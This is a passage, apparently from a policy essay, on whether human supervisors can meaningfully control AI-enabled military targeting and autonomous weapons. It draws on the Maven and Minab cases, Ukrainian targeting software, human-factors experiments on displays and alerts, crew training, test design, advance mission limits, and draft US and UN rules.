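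The Pentagon had also been cutting the staff who might have done this work. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that it launched a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. A single specialist given 1,000 targets in a day would again have 86 seconds for each. Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

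Adding posts would not immediately provide more reviewers, though. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

The pace of review was also a theme of a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights organisations and research institutes and none from the Pentagon or Palantir, which makes Maven. The hearing was therefore better suited to airing concerns than to establishing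 what had happened at Central Command. One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that operators' time to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small". He added that because software now combines so much of that intelligence, a single design flaw can cause outsized problems.

### Why reviewers need independent information

Reviewers can catch an error only if the information they see reveals it, and the staffing figures don't measure that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 1,000 targets are buildings whose use has changed since the database was last updated. Reviewers who see only the database record will approve all ten, whether they have 86 seconds or half an hour. If they also see recent satellite images that reveal the change in eight cases, they can catch those eight. A second reviewer who reads the same record won't catch any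 more, but one who checks school directories might find the other two.

Changes made after Minab partly address this. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

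The public information is probably the most valuable addition because it doesn't come from the database that was wrong. But Maven cannot correct that database, so an error it flags during one operation can return in the next unless someone changes the official record. Reviewers, especially tired ones facing a long list, may also mistake the absence of a flag for proof that a target is sound.

### Ukraine: 12,000 possible targets a week

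Ukraine's army faces a larger and more continuous flow. Its Avengers software, part of the Delta network, identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera video, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. At that rate, one person watching around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each. Giving each one five minutes would take about six people working at all times, or 25 people working 40-hour weeks.

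The actual burden is probably lighter, because not every asset that Avengers identifies becomes a target. Ukrainian officials describe the software as a filter, and people still validate the targets and decide which ones to strike with scarce munitions. That scarcity gives them a reason to be selective, and American planners in Iran may have felt less of that pressure. But many Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, so qualified reviewers are hard to spare.

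The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may come to rubber-stamp recommendations they cannot properly re-examine. It gives no figures for how often Ukrainian reviewers refuse a target or approve one by mistake, so its evidence shows a heavy workload but not a failure of review. It suggests treating approval rates near 100 per cent under a high workload as a warning sign. This is sensible, but careful review can also produce such rates when most proposals are sound. If 99 per cent are sound, a perfect reviewer of 200 proposals would refuse only two more than a careless one who approved them all.

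Ukraine no longer requires individual approval for attacks on some targets. Its Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. Intercepting an uncrewed drone is less likely to kill civilians than automatically attacking objects on the ground, so it is easier to justify.

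Avengers' lists may also be incomplete. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A reviewer who carefully checks every proposed target will catch false alarms but will not learn about the targets the software missed.

### Options the commander never sees

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls a broader version of this problem the "triage trap". The software discards the alternatives before the commander sees them, so the commander can only approve or reject what remains. Unlike automation bias, this can happen even if the commander does not trust the machine too much. Training people to be sceptical may reduce automation bias, but it does not restore the discarded options.

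Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which software monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras. A man in a simple disguise left by a side exit with his head lowered. The software did not recognise him, so it gave that camera's feed a lower priority and promoted others. An analyst found him only by rewinding the recording by hand after another sensor suggested that he had left. Talbert presents the case as an illustration rather than proof.

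Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software that generates target lists structures "the decision space before the human enters it", because it chooses which intelligence to combine, how to rank the targets and which weapons to propose for each. They complain that Directive 3000.09 does not cover such systems, because officials presume that software preserves human judgement if a person makes the final decision.

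Even before AI, commanders never saw every option, because intelligence officers decided which reports to pass on, and Talbert concedes that the failure is not new. But a commander can question an officer about what they left out, and different officers tend to leave out different things. Software applies the same criteria to every list, so an enemy who learns them can hide from all its users at once. This is a reason for concern, but nobody has yet compared how many good alternatives software discards with how many a human staff would.

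A false report about a Chinese ship shows how an early error can reach commanders as apparently settled fact. In September 2026 CNN reported that during the Iran war, American forces had prepared to board the ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Somebody discovered the mistake in time, when military aircraft were already in the air, but CNN's report does not explain how. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain where their information came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

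Even an accurate list can change which attacks commanders consider, which worries Shereshevsky more than automation bias does. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day, more than 180 times the rate. Checking whether each strike is lawful would not limit the number of attacks, because every target on an accurate list is lawful. Someone also has to ask whether the campaign needs each strike. Shereshevsky offers this as a theoretical argument and accepts that armies might seek widespread destruction even without such software.

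## Designing the system and the crew so that supervision works

Defenders of human supervision can accept most of this record and still reject the critics' conclusion, because they can blame the failures on particular consoles, procedures and training courses rather than on supervision itself. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute but had learned to act quickly. The officer whose order released the missile at the F/A-18 did not realise what the order would do. How much time supervisors need and how much they understand depend partly on design, so engineers and commanders can improve both.

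### Displays that show the plan and the evidence

A display can give the supervisor more time to decide, without slowing the weapon, by showing the planned engagement earlier. In the air-base example, the system fires at unidentified aircraft within 40 kilometres. If the plan appears only when the software assigns the interceptor, the supervisor may have only a few seconds. Showing it while the aircraft is still 60 kilometres away adds more than two minutes. This doesn't help against a missile that the radar first detects seconds from impact. Early plans also change often, so the screen may fill with engagements that never take place.

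A display can also counter the loss of awareness by showing why the system proposes an attack. The supervisor needs to see which sensors support the identification, how old their reports are and whether they disagree. If the display had warned the Gettysburg's crew that the ship's own identification equipment had failed, they would have known that a missing reply meant little. The display should show the current mode beside any command whose effect depends on it, so that an officer about to ready a launcher can see that the launcher will fire at once. It should also count down to the last moment when the attack can be stopped, so that the supervisor can see whether there is time for another check.

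Cowen and Williams add that automation should report when it is compensating for a fault and how fast the problem is growing, and should hand back control in stages, because compensating can hide the fault. In their example, an uncrewed boat raises its engine power to hold position against a strong current or with a propeller fouled by seaweed. The boat seems to be doing well until the engine reaches full power, and then it fails suddenly. A targeting network could similarly warn its crew that it was identifying aircraft with one radar instead of three.

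Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what a system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on such displays. The overall trend was favourable, and the extra information increased workload in only two experiments. Nine experiments measured situation awareness, which improved in only some of them. In 12 of the 17 experiments, the participants had no expertise in the task.

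The review includes experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, and the results depended on where the information appeared. When the screens showed automatic activity next to each plant component, operators detected more faults and responded to them faster. When an automated agent ran the whole plant and its activity appeared on separate displays, operators handled faults no better, detected fewer deviations and did fewer checks. For a weapons console, this suggests putting the evidence for an identification on or beside the track rather than on a second screen.

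The most useful experiment for judging a veto measures responses to correct and wrong advice separately. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle. In half of the missions, graphs also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the software had overlooked the rain, the graph had no rain symbol, so an attentive student could find the mistake.

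| Average result | Basic display | Display with the software's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Participants with the fuller display worked faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the software more, but they caught practically no more of its mistakes. They also made fewer false vetoes, which is valuable for supervision. Suppose a supervisor caught mistakes and made false vetoes at the same rates with a weapon that is wrong in 1 per cent of engagements. With the basic display, the vetoes would be worthwhile only if a wrongful attack were at least 19 times as bad as wrongly stopping a justified one. With the fuller display, it would need to be only 12 times as bad.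 The supervisor would save practically no more victims but would obstruct fewer justified attacks, so a commander would have less reason to remove the veto.

These rates may not carry over to a weapon that seldom errs. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the software would be. Explanations helped people reject wrong advice only when the software was less reliable, possibly because people using the more reliable software no longer read the explanations closely. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that explanations usually make people's use of advice more accurate, but that some experiments found no benefit or a greater tendency to agree with the advice. Explanations therefore seem to help least with the critics' fourth premise, which concerns trust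 in a machine that is nearly always right.

Designers could try to protect the supervisor's independence by showing the evidence and hiding the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with a similar task in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Participants seemed to study the evidence more closely when they had no recommendation, but they decided more slowly and less accurately. Extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

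The system can be explained to supervisors before an engagement, when they have more time to read. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of software that gave correct advice on 28 of 32 manoeuvres. Participants who were told beforehand which factors the software weighed followed its advice more and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment. Displaying the software's confidence during the task brought no benefit. The comparison with the earlier experiment is weaker than a randomised one because the software's rules had also changed. The result still suggests that a crew should learn how the system classifies aircraft before the shift, so that the display need only show what is unusual about the current aircraft.

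### Alerts for doubtful cases

Software can reduce the number of engagements a supervisor must examine by flagging only the doubtful ones. This gives the supervisor more time for each and a reason to look closely, which counters misplaced trust. The simplest version raises an alert whenever the system's confidence in an identification falls below a set level.

The experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the gain from alerting supervisors only to the less confident recommendations. About half of the participants saw the software's confidence rating for each recommendation. Out of every 100 recommendations, 50 were rated "highly confident", of which 5 were wrong, and 50 were rated "somewhat confident", of which 20 were wrong. Reviewing only the "somewhat confident" recommendations would have halved the number of reviews and still covered 20 of the 25 errors.

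Participants rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice in the less confident half and 64 per cent in the more confident half. At those rates, a person who reviewed everything would catch 18 of the 25 errors, and a person who reviewed only the alerts would catch about 15. The second person might catch more if halving the workload left more time for each review, but would still miss all 5 errors that raised no alert.

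The main weakness of alerts based on a classifier's uncertainty is that they miss confident errors, which are the ones a supervisor is most needed to catch. A supervisor who has learned to wait for alerts is less likely to notice such an error than one who never had them. During the Cold War, a Soviet early-warning computer reported incoming American missiles and rated its data as highly reliable. An alert triggered by low confidence would not have gone off, but the officer on duty judged the missile warning false and did not pass it on, as Jensen and Sharp recount in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*.

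Designers can partly correct for this with triggers that do not depend on the classifier's confidence. The system could alert the supervisor to any planned engagement near a civil air route, or to any target that appeared without a plausible launch point. It could also send a random sample of confident identifications for review. A one-in-ten sample would stop few errors directly, but over thousands of identifications it would show how often the system was confident and wrong.

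People can also misuse a warning that the software is unsure. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who could see the software's changing confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them did the opposite of any low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. A supervisor who did this with a missile-defence system would veto every low-confidence engagement, including those against real missiles. The alert should therefore show the reason for the doubt, such as conflicting sensors or an old report, and a check that could settle it.

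### Commands that stop, pause and recall

A supervisor who has recognised a mistake may still fail to stop the attack in time if the menu is slow to use. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an engagement, which suggests providing more kinds of command than "stop this shot". A single control could hold all fire, or hold fire at everything in one area. If six engagements begin at once and the supervisor knows that one is wrong but not which, holding all six stops the wrongful attack along with five justified ones. Holding all six is worthwhile if the wrongful attack is more than five times as bad as losing a justified one.

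Whether a hold-fire command works depends on how it defines the group it covers. In 2003, a hold on "aircraft" would have saved neither the Tornado nor the F/A-18, because the software had labelled both as missiles. A hold based on location, height or direction of flight does not depend on the label. When drones share a software error, the useful command is one that holds every drone running that software.

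A temporary hold also lets the supervisor act on a suspicion without first proving it, which suits people who have little time and incomplete understanding. Suppose a wrongful attack is four times as bad as cancelling a justified one. The supervisor should then cancel only if the chance of a mistake exceeds 20 per cent. If a ten-second pause does a tenth of the harm of cancelling a justified attack, and the extra time would reveal half of all mistakes, pausing is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 5 per cent. This advantage disappears against a missile that is ten seconds away, because pausing for that long has the same effect as cancelling.

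The system could also pause automatically when sensors conflict or when the supervisor does not respond. Pausing when the supervisor does not respond in effect turns a veto into a requirement for approval, with the same danger for a ship under missile attack. An enemy who learned these rules could trigger a pause by sending decoys to make the sensors conflict or by jamming the supervisor's link. Automatic pauses therefore suit drones hunting vehicles better than last-ditch defence.

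Ending a pause needs as much care as starting one. The 2003 launcher standby was in effect a pause, and lifting it fired the missile that hit the F/A-18. A safer design would discard any engagement waiting when the pause began and make the system propose it again with current data.

The ability to recall a missile after launch gives the supervisor a last chance to stop the attack, but only if new information arrives during the flight. The Patriot crew could have aborted that interceptor, but their screen still showed the target as a ballistic missile. A recall command would be more useful if the system kept checking the target after launch and displayed any behaviour that contradicted its classification, such as slowing down or turning towards a friendly base.

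These commands don't help if supervisors are afraid to use them. Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate more as weapons become more accurate, because they will doubt their own judgement whenever it differs from the machine's. They want armed forces to build in command pathways for people to take back control, and to encourage their use. They also want anyone whose wrongful intervention leads to harm to be held responsible, unless the circumstances justified the decision. That exception has to be generous, because if investigators examine every veto but ignore the errors that supervisors let through, the safest course for an anxious operator is to do nothing.

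### Limiting the load on each supervisor

Designers can also limit how many engagements a supervisor handles at once, because good displays and commands still fail if too many arrive together. In one simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse. The result supports a cap, but the right number depends on the task, because redirecting missiles is different work from checking identifications.

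A cap on simultaneous engagements also needs a rule for targets that appear once the cap is reached. Parked trucks can wait until the supervisor is free, so the supervisor keeps control. Missiles arriving in a salvo can't wait, so the system has to engage any above the cap without supervision. The cap doesn't preserve human control over those engagements, but it does at least provide an accurate record of which ones were supervised.

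In the earlier example of six simultaneous engagements, one person had time for only one review, so reviewing all six would take six people. A crew can gain more by giving its members different tasks. One member could watch the system's mode and the health of its sensors, another could investigate doubtful tracks, and a third could stay in contact with air-traffic controllers. Each would have information that the others lacked, whereas six people looking at the same screen might all accept the same false label.

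Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by the harm they could do to a mission. Having one operator manage the system's settings and control its fire ranked as the least harmful on average, while failing to understand one's own role in the situation ranked third. The rankings suggest that giving people separate jobs achieves little unless they also know how the jobs fit together.

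Another way to limit the load is to change the level of automation with demand. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, proposes this for people who command several robotic vehicles. In air defence, the crew would identify and engage targets step by step when traffic was light, and the system would take over more steps as traffic increased. Regular manual work would maintain the crew's awareness and skill, which answers the critics' third premise.

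But the system would then take over at the busiest moment, when a mistake is hardest to catch. Each change of level also risks the kind of mode error that destroyed the F/A-18. Crews would be safer if the system changed levels rarely and announced each change. It should also require a deliberate order before any change that lets it fire without approval. Otherwise, an enemy might switch off human approval by launching enough decoys.

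### Training for a machine that is sometimes wrong

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, who ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the top problem, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Failing to take in critical information scored 5.6, and automation bias scored 3.0. Crews may rank automation bias low because it is a smaller problem, or because people do not notice it in themselves. Warrant officers, the army's technical specialists, worried about it more than others did, but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

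Training can address all three of the critics' premises about human limits. A crew that recognises a familiar pattern needs less time, understands more and knows when to be suspicious. After the 2003 shootdowns, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compared how long different organisations prepared people for such work.

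| Job | Preparation before qualifying |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Army Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the American enlisted operators' classroom course covered maintenance. Israeli operators also took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed automatically came off alert duty. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israeli training times are right, and they do not compare how many mistakes the two countries' crews made. The table therefore shows that the US Army treated the job as easier than similar organisations did, but it does not show how many errors longer training would prevent.

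The kind of practice matters as well as its length. Hawley and colleagues recommend deliberate practice, in which an expert watches closely and explains why each decision was good or bad. Much of the unit training they observed was closer to free play, with crews running through a scenario and getting little useful feedback. They also ask whether operators should first learn the job with less automation, since operators who have only ever accepted labels may never learn what evidence to look for, as they would by identifying aircraft by hand. They leave the question open, and it would be a good subject for an experiment.

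To counter misplaced trust, crews need to practise with a system that fails. Hawley and colleagues want developers to find the conditions in which the system becomes unreliable, work out why, and tell crews honestly what they found. Operators could then trust it in some situations and check it in others. Hawley adds in a later paper that trainees need "tough cases" that stretch their understanding.

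The Defense Science Board recommended putting surprises into training. Hawley and colleagues agree, but note that once instructors add the false missile of 2003 to the course, it stops being a surprise, and crews learn to spot only that fault. Because the next failure will look different, instructors have to keep inventing new failures and teach crews to look for contradictions in general. Even then, Hawley and colleagues doubt whether well-prepared operators can always judge when to trust the system.

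Good habits also depend on the organisation. Hawley compares Patriot units with air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft-carrier deck crews, which have few accidents despite dangerous conditions. Their members stay alert to small signs of trouble, which he calls "intelligent wariness". He judged in 2017 that Patriot units did not meet this standard. Several of these organisations had to build their own culture, often in conflict with the larger body they belonged to, so an army cannot get the same result just by lengthening a training course.

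### A test that supervision could fail

A manufacturer or commander can install all these measures and still not know whether they work. To test whether a crew supervises a weapon effectively, evaluators need a claim with numbers in it. For example, a commander might claim that crews handling up to four engagements at once stop at least 80 per cent of wrong engagements in time and no more than 1 per cent of right ones. Evaluators could then try to disprove this by inserting realistic errors into long exercises with a heavy workload.

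In a test of whether a crew can veto an attack, the crew must not know when an error is coming, or whether one will come at all. Many laboratory tasks reveal this. *Don't blame me* (2026), for example, used a sound to announce every critical moment in a simulated drone flight. Participants watched for another ten seconds and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. That procedure can test how people choose, but not whether they would have noticed the problem without the sound. Most shifts in the test should contain no errors, and some errors should come with high system confidence and no alert.

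The errors should also resemble real ones, such as a false track, an airliner with a broken radio, or a system in a different mode from the one the crew expects. People outside both the crew and the manufacturer should devise the errors and change them every time. Evaluators have to record which errors the crew could have detected from the information available. A crew that misses a detectable error may need training, but if the error was undetectable, the system needs another source of information.

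To compare crews fairly, evaluators can use the method in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), where every participant watches the same recorded robot run until they intervene, and software then simulates what follows. A weapons exercise could replay the same attack for every crew and calculate which targets each crew's commands would have saved. The crew's workload should sometimes rise gradually and sometimes jump. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) uses this distinction in its experiments on people watching groups of drones.

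Evaluators would count the wrong engagements that crews stopped and the right ones they stopped by mistake, and would time each veto from the moment the planned engagement appeared. A veto that comes too late to stop the attack counts as a miss, even if the reasoning behind it was good. The average veto time can mislead, because a crew that usually stops an attack with five seconds to spare may still be too late in a quarter of cases.

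The exercise has to be large because it needs many errors, and they must be rare, since rarity is part of what makes supervision hard. If the crews stop 6 of 10 inserted errors, and the errors are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent, so the claim of 80 per cent could still be true. If they stop 60 of 100, the interval runs from about 50 to 69 per cent, and the claim can be rejected. Inserting 100 errors at a rate of one per 100 engagements takes 10,000 engagements, or 50 crews handling 200 each. This is expensive, though much of the expense is simulator time. Making errors more frequent would save money but teach the crews to expect them.

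The published evidence falls well short of this. Hawley describes repeated mistakes in Patriot's operational tests but does not say how many errors were inserted, stopped or missed. Tatasciore and colleagues did measure a rate, and found that students rejected 73 per cent of the software's wrong advice. But the students knew the software was unreliable, saw an error in one mission in four on average, and learned the outcome each time. A crew that rarely sees an error or learns the outcome could do considerably worse, although its members would know their job far better than the students knew theirs.

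A failed test would still be useful to a commander if it showed the conditions in which supervision failed. Crews might meet the standard with two engagements at once and fail with six, or recognise airliners reliably over open sea but not near an airport. The commander could then permit automatic fire only in the conditions in which the crews had met the standard.

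## Limits set before activation, and what current rules require

A commander who permits automatic fire only in conditions where crews have passed a test controls the weapon before anyone switches it on. Some defenders of supervised weapons base their whole case on such decisions, provided there is good evidence that the weapon will stay within its limits. In their view, the last-second veto is then only an extra safeguard.

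The United States took a similar position at the UN in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). The paper described US policy as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". It added that the machine need not assess whether a target is lawful, because people can ensure lawful use in other ways.

### How limits contain an error that nobody notices

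Commanders can limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The *Rolling text* (2025) includes all four limits. It is a draft by the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Commanders can also keep a weapon away from places and times where many civilians are present.

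In a hypothetical example, forty drones, each able to make one attack, hunt for rocket launchers. Their software mistakes a certain type of farm trailer for a launcher every time, and the supervisor never notices. The enemy has moved its launchers away, so every attack is a mistake. Together the drones search 50 square kilometres an hour for up to 12 hours, and the area has one such trailer per 10 square kilometres.

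| Limits in force | Ground searched | Trailers attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 km² | 40, one for each drone |
| An area of 200 km² | 200 km² | 20 |
| The same area without its farmland, where 12 of the 20 trailers stand | 100 km² | 8 |
| The same, for one hour only | 50 km² | About 4 |
| The same, with at most two engagements | Up to 50 km² | 2 |

The limits on place and time work by keeping the drones away from trailers, so they depend on the commander knowing roughly where the trailers are. If farmers had moved all 20 trailers onto the permitted land, the drones would have found about ten of them in the hour. The cap would still have limited the drones to two engagements. If each engagement can kill at most five people, the commander knows before launch that unnoticed errors can kill at most ten.

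The cap makes the attack less effective against real targets. If ten real launchers had been in the area, at least eight would have survived. The commander can authorise further attacks, though, and while the drones hold fire, someone can study the video of the first two wrecks, which is far easier than judging a target seconds before impact. If headquarters renews the authorisation without checking the video, the cap only delays the remaining mistakes.

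A cap on the number of engagements suits a hunt for vehicles better than the defence of a ship, because an attacker could use up the ship's cap with decoys before sending real missiles. Limits on area are more useful in air defence. For example, a safe corridor for returning aircraft might have saved the Tornado in 2003, however the software classified it.

Limiting the drones to rocket launchers would not have saved the trailers, because the software misidentified them as launchers. A limit on target type can prevent a different mistake, in which the software identifies an object correctly but attacks it after it has stopped being a lawful target. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because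 other objects are lawful targets only when they are used in certain ways. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilian passengers again by the time a weapon strikes it.

There is some evidence that careful planning protects civilians. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan changed how they planned operations, for example by using surveillance to establish what normal civilian activity looked like. According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation, the data suggest that these changes reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. CNA expects human control of autonomous weapons to be most effective when people exercise it throughout the targeting process. But people made the firing decisions in Afghanistan, so the evidence doesn't show that planning can replace a supervisor.

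### Human judgement over a weapon's whole life

Some legal scholars extend this reasoning from the commander's plan to the weapon's whole life cycle. They accept that operators have the limits the critics describe, so they argue that human control comes from the combined judgements of software designers, commanders and operators.

The operator still has three tasks in this network: guiding the weapon, observing it and terminating its mission. An operator might guide the forty drones by authorising an update to their target data. To observe them, the operator would check that they still do what the commander intended and, if the software learns during the mission, supervise what it learns. Terminating the mission is a broader power than vetoing one attack, and the operator can often use it earlier, for instance after seeing that the harvest has begun.

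The trailer error shows why setting limits before activation is attractive. A designer could have included farm trailers in the training images, a tester could have flown the drones over a working farm, and the commander could have excluded farmland, all with days or weeks to think. Officials buying the weapon have a similar opportunity. In a notice for an event on military procurement, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase when buyers specify how people and the machine will interact, and when legal reviews take place.

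Involving more people does not guarantee more control. Suppose the designer, the tester and the commander each catch half of all errors. If they catch them independently, only one error in eight gets past all three. But if they all rely on the same collection of images, and it contains no trailers, all three will miss the trailer error. Each may also assume that another has checked. A drone may still attack a particular object that no one in the network has considered, so this approach does not satisfy critics who, like Heyns, want a fresh human decision about each use of force.

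### Certifying performance instead of relying on the operator

Mary Cummings prefers proof that the weapon performs well to having a person watch it. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she calls "meaningful human control" ill-defined and argues for "meaningful human certification", which Heller later endorsed.

A senior decision-maker first certifies the target and the conditions for attacking it. Engineers then have to show that the weapon outperforms people in similar circumstances, including when the situation changes.

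Cummings supports the argument with two American mistakes. In one of them, in 1994, F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. The people in control had to identify a moving target under time pressure, and a supervisor deciding whether to veto an attack must make the same kind of judgement.

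In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target, a warehouse, was about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the mistake. Teams usually plan attacks on fixed targets days or weeks ahead, so Cummings thinks the most meaningful human control over them is the final approval of the target. A pilot who is busy flying and watching for enemy missiles can add little control.

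Cummings concludes that some weapons already meet the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. The Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, steers by comparing the ground with stored images, without machine learning. Cummings argues that armed forces would have a duty to use autonomous weapons if those weapons ever proved better than people against moving targets. But in 2019 machine-learned vision fell far short of that, and engineers could not predict when it would misidentify an object. Image recognition has improved a good deal since, but engineers cannot tell from a higher average accuracy where the remaining errors will occur.

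The embassy bombing also shows that certification can fail at the first step, and the attack on the school in Minab was a similar failure. Cummings accepts that people will make such mistakes but says it is clear who is accountable for them. After Minab, it was not clear who had failed to verify the target. Certification would need a record of who approved each target and what evidence they saw. Cummings also wants the United States to stop shielding weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they have a stronger reason to test properly.

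### What people cannot settle in advance

Certifying that a weapon rarely errs takes many tests. Engineers would need about 3,000 error-free tests to be 95 per cent confident that it errs in fewer than one engagement in 1,000. A simulator can run that many, but the result applies only to conditions like those in the simulation. According to a transcript of the UN talks, one delegation asked for tests under conditions that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, doubts that the proposed testing would be reliable for more complex systems. Engineers may also have to repeat much of the work after a significant software update.

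Targeting networks also make it hard to decide what to certify. The UN expert group's final report describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a network may change which sensor finds a target, which software validates it and which weapon attacks it. It may therefore not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon system. Engineers might certify drones with one set of sensors, and the network might then send the drones data from a different set during an operation.

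Even when a weapon is well tested, the facts its commander relied on can change while it operates. If civilians enter an empty area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that some will arrive is about 10 per cent during a one-hour mission and about 70 per cent during a 12-hour mission. Short missions reduce this risk but do not remove it. Restricting the weapon to purely military objects does not remove it either, since civilians may walk past a tank or its crew may surrender. The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

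The law of war prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage can change after launch, so current facts are important. A launcher that threatens a city in the morning may be out of ammunition by noon, and a family may have taken shelter beside it. At the UN talks in September 2026, Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, and does not require anyone to foresee a weapon's effects. That leaves open what counts as "before the attack". If one authorisation covers forty engagements over 12 hours, the commander's information may be 12 hours old when the last drone dives.

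Advance limits therefore work best with a supervisor who can suspend the mission when its assumptions fail. The supervisor must know that civilians have arrived, but need not identify every trailer. The limits also give the supervisor more time, since civilians may enter an area well before a drone selects something near them. If civilians arrive only seconds before the attack, the critics' argument about time applies again.

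### What current rules require of the supervisor

A law can require proof that supervisors stop wrong attacks in time, or only a means of stopping the weapon. Two recent drafts address this in some detail. One is the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026 and described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The other is the UN expert group's draft of December 2025.

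| | Senate committee's text | UN expert group's December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Supervision by operators, with "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Stopping the weapon | A method to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that enable manual control | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself |
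| Information for people | Adequate monitoring data | Understandable interfaces, and training in the system's capabilities and limits |
| Testing | Tests in realistic environments against adaptive enemies | Tests that include realistic simulations |
| After a failure | Records of how the system selected targets, and a store of data on failures and near misses | Internal investigation and reporting of incidents that may be unlawful |

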